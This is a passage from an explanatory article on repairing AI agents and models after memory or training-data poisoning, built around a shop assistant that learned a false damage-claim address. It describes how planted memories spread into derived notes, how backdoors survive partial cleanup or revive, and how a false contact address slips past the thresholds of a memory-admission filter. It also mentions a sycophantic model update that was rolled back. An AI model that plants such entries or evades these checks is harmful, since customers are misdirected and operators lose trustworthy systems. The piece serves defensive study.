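The record should also separate what a customer said from what the assistant read elsewhere. "My vase arrived broken" and "file damage claims here" may both be saved as notes about the same customer, although only the first came from her. The two must stay distinct when notes are later rewritten. Lin and colleagues discuss work by Louck (2026) on how a claim can appear to gain authority when an agent summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted sources agree with it. Louck's rule ties an entry's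 authority to its authenticated origin, so summarising a web page can't turn its contents into a user's instruction. A formal check supports the rule, but the rule works only if the software labels origins correctly.

Knowing an entry's source doesn't show whether the entry is true. The courier's page is normally reliable but could still be wrong, and an unfamiliar website may be right. In another study that Lin and colleagues cite, giving entries from untrusted sources a lower rank could restore accuracy after poisoning but could also exclude true information from those sources.

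Training data need similar records, including which account submitted an example, who labelled it and which version of the model drafted the reply. The version matters because the training store may contain drafts written by a poisoned model rather than by an attacker. MITRE ATLAS also advises companies to let only approved users access training data, and to restrict internal access to production models (AML.M0005). These limits protect the saved versions that the shop may need for its repair and reduce the number of people inside the company who could be responsible, but they do little to stop an attacker who is a customer.

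### Deleting the first entry isn't enough

By 24 March the assistant may have recorded sending a dozen damage claims to the false address, and condensed those records into a lesson on handling such claims. If the shop deletes only the note from 3 March, the assistant can still find the address in the lesson. Lin and colleagues list other places where traces can remain, including conversation logs, summaries, search indexes and shared stores.

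One study in their survey (Shang and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem in an agent that learned new skills from its earlier ones. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The second test assumed perfect knowledge of which skills came from which, so a company would need very complete provenance records to do the same.

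Deleting every descendant can also destroy a lot of unpoisoned material. LinEra, a system also described by Lin and colleagues, treats a memory as dependent on everything in the model's context when the memory was written. If someone deletes a random 1% of all conversation turns, a memory that depends on four turns has a 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup>, or about 4%, chance of losing at least one source. For a memory that depends on 100 turns, the chance is 63%. The table shows the results when LinEra's developers deleted 1% of turns from ten long conversations. The last column gives the agent's score on questions about those conversations, measured before the system rebuilt any memories.

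| How the agent wrote its memories | Derived memories erased | Question-answering score (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| From four turns at a time | 3.8% | 31.8 → 30.7 |
| From whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 → 13.8 |

An agent that writes small, narrow notes is therefore much cheaper to repair, but the company has to choose this design before an incident.

Quarantine is less drastic than deletion. The shop hides suspect entries from the assistant's searches but keeps them as evidence, and restores any that turn out to be accurate. Zep Agent Skills, a product in the survey, does something similar automatically. It links each part of a skill to the past runs that support it. If somebody deletes one of those runs, the product hides the skill from search until the skill is repaired.

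In *MemSecBench*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can clean up their own memories. They ran 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and language model, and 84.2% of the attempts planted a false memory. They then gave the agent a standard clean-up request that didn't identify the false entry. A repair counted as successful only if the agent removed or neutralised the false memory and kept every honest memory it was supposed to keep. Agents did this in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. Replacing an agent's built-in memory with another memory system changed the success rate by up to 41.3 percentage points.

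Each of these repairs started from the memory as it was just after the poisoned write, before the entry could influence later tasks. An incident lasting three weeks would probably leave more to clean up, but an investigator who had already found the false address could tell the agent exactly what to remove.

### Rolling back a memory

If the shop can't trace all the descendants, it can restore the whole memory to a date before they existed. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a complete snapshot of memory at every write. A user can ask in ordinary language to undo a change, and the system looks for the matching version. After the rollback, the agent can read only what that version contained. In tests on long conversations with changing facts, agents using this system gave answers more consistent with the restored version than agents that relied on prompting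 or retrieval alone.

A full rollback is simple, but it also discards good notes. If the assistant has saved 900 notes since 3 March and only 15 contain the false address, the shop loses 885 good ones. The shop could rebuild those from the original conversations, leaving out the courier's page. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI can instead restore earlier versions of individual memories, but the shop would have to find every affected entry itself.

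Restoring a snapshot can also bring back data that should stay deleted. If a customer asked the shop on 10 March to erase her health details, a snapshot from 2 March still contains them. Lin and colleagues therefore require a rollback to reapply deletions and changes in access rights made after the snapshot. Rolling back memory also can't undo what the agent has already done in the outside world, so the shop still has to contact the customers the agent sent to the fake site.

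### Why deleting training data doesn't repair the model

Deleting a false example is easy to undo in some very simple models. If c is the mean of n points, removing a point x gives a new mean of (n·c − x)/(n − 1), exactly as if x had never been there. A language model has no such formula. Training changes its weights θ in small steps:

θ<sub>t+1</sub> = θ<sub>t</sub> − η · g(θ<sub>t</sub>, B<sub>t</sub>)

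Here B<sub>t</sub> is the batch of examples at step t, g is the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest, and η is the step size. Each step starts from weights shaped by all the previous batches. A false example in batch 50 therefore affects the updates from batch 51 and every later batch. Subtracting the change made at step 50 wouldn't reverse those later effects.

The shop has three ways to repair the model.

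| Repair | What the shop needs to know | Main cost | How poison can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | When the poisoning began | Loses everything the model has learned since | The earlier version is already poisoned |
| Retrain without the suspect data | Which examples are false | Computing and staff time | Some false examples remain unidentified |
| Machine unlearning | At least some of the false examples | Possible loss of accuracy on other tasks | The method removes only part of the effect |

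The fastest way to restore a poisoned system is to return to an earlier version, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update to ChatGPT. But in the seven-month attack on the shop's refund rate, last month's version would be almost as badly poisoned as the current one. The shop would have to go back to the version from before the first false case, and would lose everything the system had learned from genuine cases in those seven months.

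After restoring an older version of its model, a company could retrain it on the honest data collected since. In work on deleting private data, researchers judge other methods against retraining from scratch. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) explains why retraining can fail after poisoning. A company asked to delete somebody's data knows which data to remove, but a company whose model was poisoned may have found only some of the false examples, and the new model can learn the same backdoor from the rest.

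Removing most of the poison may not be enough. If the shop removed 200 of the 250 false refund cases, the remaining 50 would lower the refund rate in its data from 70% to 66.7%, a much smaller error than before. But a backdoor may not weaken in the same way. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create one, so an attacker who planted 500 might still succeed after half were removed.

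Machine unlearning tries to produce the model that retraining would have produced, with less computation. The results for poisoning are discouraging. Pawelczyk and colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of a 2024 paper, *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image classifier, assuming that the owner had already identified the poisoned data, and found that their effectiveness varied considerably with the type and setting of the attack. When the number of images with false labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000, one method could no longer preserve the model's accuracy.

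Schoepf and Foster designed their method for owners who have found only part of the poison. They report that it removed poison better than the method it builds on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. An attacker can also target the unlearning process. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users could submit data designed to take a lot of time and computation to remove.

For the shop, which fine-tunes an existing model every month, retraining from an old version is probably affordable and easier to trust than unlearning. Retraining would cost much more for a developer that finds poison in its pretraining data. Splitting the data in advance can also help. If the shop trains 50 small classifiers for refund decisions, each on a different part of the data, it can remove a false case by retraining only the classifier that learned from it.

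### Test the repair before learning resumes

The shop should test the repaired assistant on its trusted reference set and on requests like those that exposed the problem. For the false address, these would be questions about broken goods, asked in different ways and over several sessions. If 300 tests of this second kind produce no failures, the shop can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate on such requests is below 1%.

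Lin and colleagues describe a test that compares an agent whose memory once held some information with an otherwise identical agent that never saw it. This comparison can show where any remaining error comes from. If only the first of two such assistants gives out the false address, traces must remain in its memory. If both do, the address is reaching them some other way, perhaps because the courier hasn't repaired its page. The survey also distinguishes what an agent finds through ordinary searches from what it can recover by reading the surviving records directly. A false entry may stop appearing in searches but remain in the store.

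Passing these tests doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone. Sanderson and colleagues found that a little new poison can revive a backdoor that clean training has suppressed, so the shop also has to change what its system learns from in future. MITRE ATLAS advises developers to clean training data before training and to repeat this regularly for models that keep learning (AML.M0007). After an incident, the shop should also search its older data for the pattern it just found, because its previous checks would have missed it.

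### What should an agent be allowed to save?

The assistant's memory also needs stricter rules for accepting new entries. The shop could pay staff to approve each one, but they would have to read thousands of notes and might still miss some attacks. *MemPoison* found that checking entries as they are saved mainly stops openly harmful ones. These checks are less effective against entries that become harmful only when the agent retrieves them together or when a particular trigger appears.

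*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested an automatic alternative called AM-Sentry. A language model judges each proposed memory before the agent saves it, and a second check can screen memories when the agent retrieves them. In the middle of its three levels of strictness, the judge scores how useful (u) and trustworthy (r) the information is, what type it is (t), and how well it can identify the origin (o). The system saves the memory only if

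0.6u + 0.4r > 0.4 and t · (1 − o) < 0.6

The second condition is meant to stop dangerous entries. The table applies the suggested scores to some examples.

| Proposed memory | t | o | t · (1 − o) | Passes the second condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in an untrusted email | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.80 | No |
| Instruction in a client's email | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Workflow in an untrusted email | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.56 | Yes |
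| Contact details in an untrusted email | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | Yes |
| Fact from an unknown source | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

A false contact address passes easily, and it also meets the first condition if the judge considers it essential. The paper's main example of an attack is a false change of email address, so this weakness may partly explain why the middle level performed poorly. Agents running on Gemini-2.5-Flash still saved 70% to 84% of the poisoned memories at that level.

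The strictest level uses seven checks, including whether an entry could change the agent's behaviour and whether it contradicts other memories. A second judge then looks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. Without a defence, agents saved about 98% of the poisoned memories. With the strictest level, agents running on three of the four models saved 15% on average, but those running on Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist, saved 77%. After the researchers added the check at retrieval, attacks changed the agent's behaviour less than 12% of the time on the first three models and 20% of the time on Llama.

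The reported loss of usefulness was small. For A-Mem, the memory system the paper analyses in most detail, the score for matching correct answers usually fell by 0.01 to 0.04, though Llama also blocked many legitimate memories. The researchers measured this on a simulated working week they had written themselves. Their attackers didn't know about the defence, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would work against an attacker who writes emails to pass the checklist.

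Expiry dates can limit the damage from entries that pass. Chen and colleagues give the example of a supplier's document with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. An agent that saves the instructions without the date may send money to the wrong account in July. A fixed lifetime for every entry is simpler, but false information can outlast it if the assistant copies it into new entries. With a 15-day limit, the shop's false address from 3 March would disappear on 18 March, but an entry that the assistant derived from it on 17 March would last until 1 April. If the assistant keeps making new copies before the old ones expire, the address never disappears. Each derived entry should therefore inherit the expiry date of its source.

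### What does Article 15 of the EU AI Act require?

Article 15 of the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require high-risk AI systems to be protected against both feedback loops and poisoning, under its requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Paragraph 4 covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn after being placed on the market or put into service". Even if nobody attacks the system, developers must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. It also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make a system robust.

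Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to change a system's behaviour by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that manipulate training data. Filtering incoming data would therefore not be enough if the provider could not respond to poison that got through.

Neither paragraph 4 nor paragraph 5 mentions agent memory. The feedback loop in paragraph 4 closely resembles what happens when an agent reads its own notes, but it is debatable whether an agent with fixed weights "continues to learn". Paragraph 5 probably covers a planted memory, since its general rule isn't limited to training data.

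The Act's high-risk category includes AI used for purposes listed in its Annex III, such as assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants or deciding admissions to education. It also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as some medical devices. A 2026 law, the Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for the regulated products. A bank's model for predicting whether borrowers will default would normally be covered, but the shop's refund assistant probably would not.

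Under Article 40, once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in its Official Journal, a system that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were still drafting standards for the Act when the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and the Commission cited the late standards as a reason. Article 15 doesn't specify how much poisoned data a system must withstand or how quickly a provider must restore the system.
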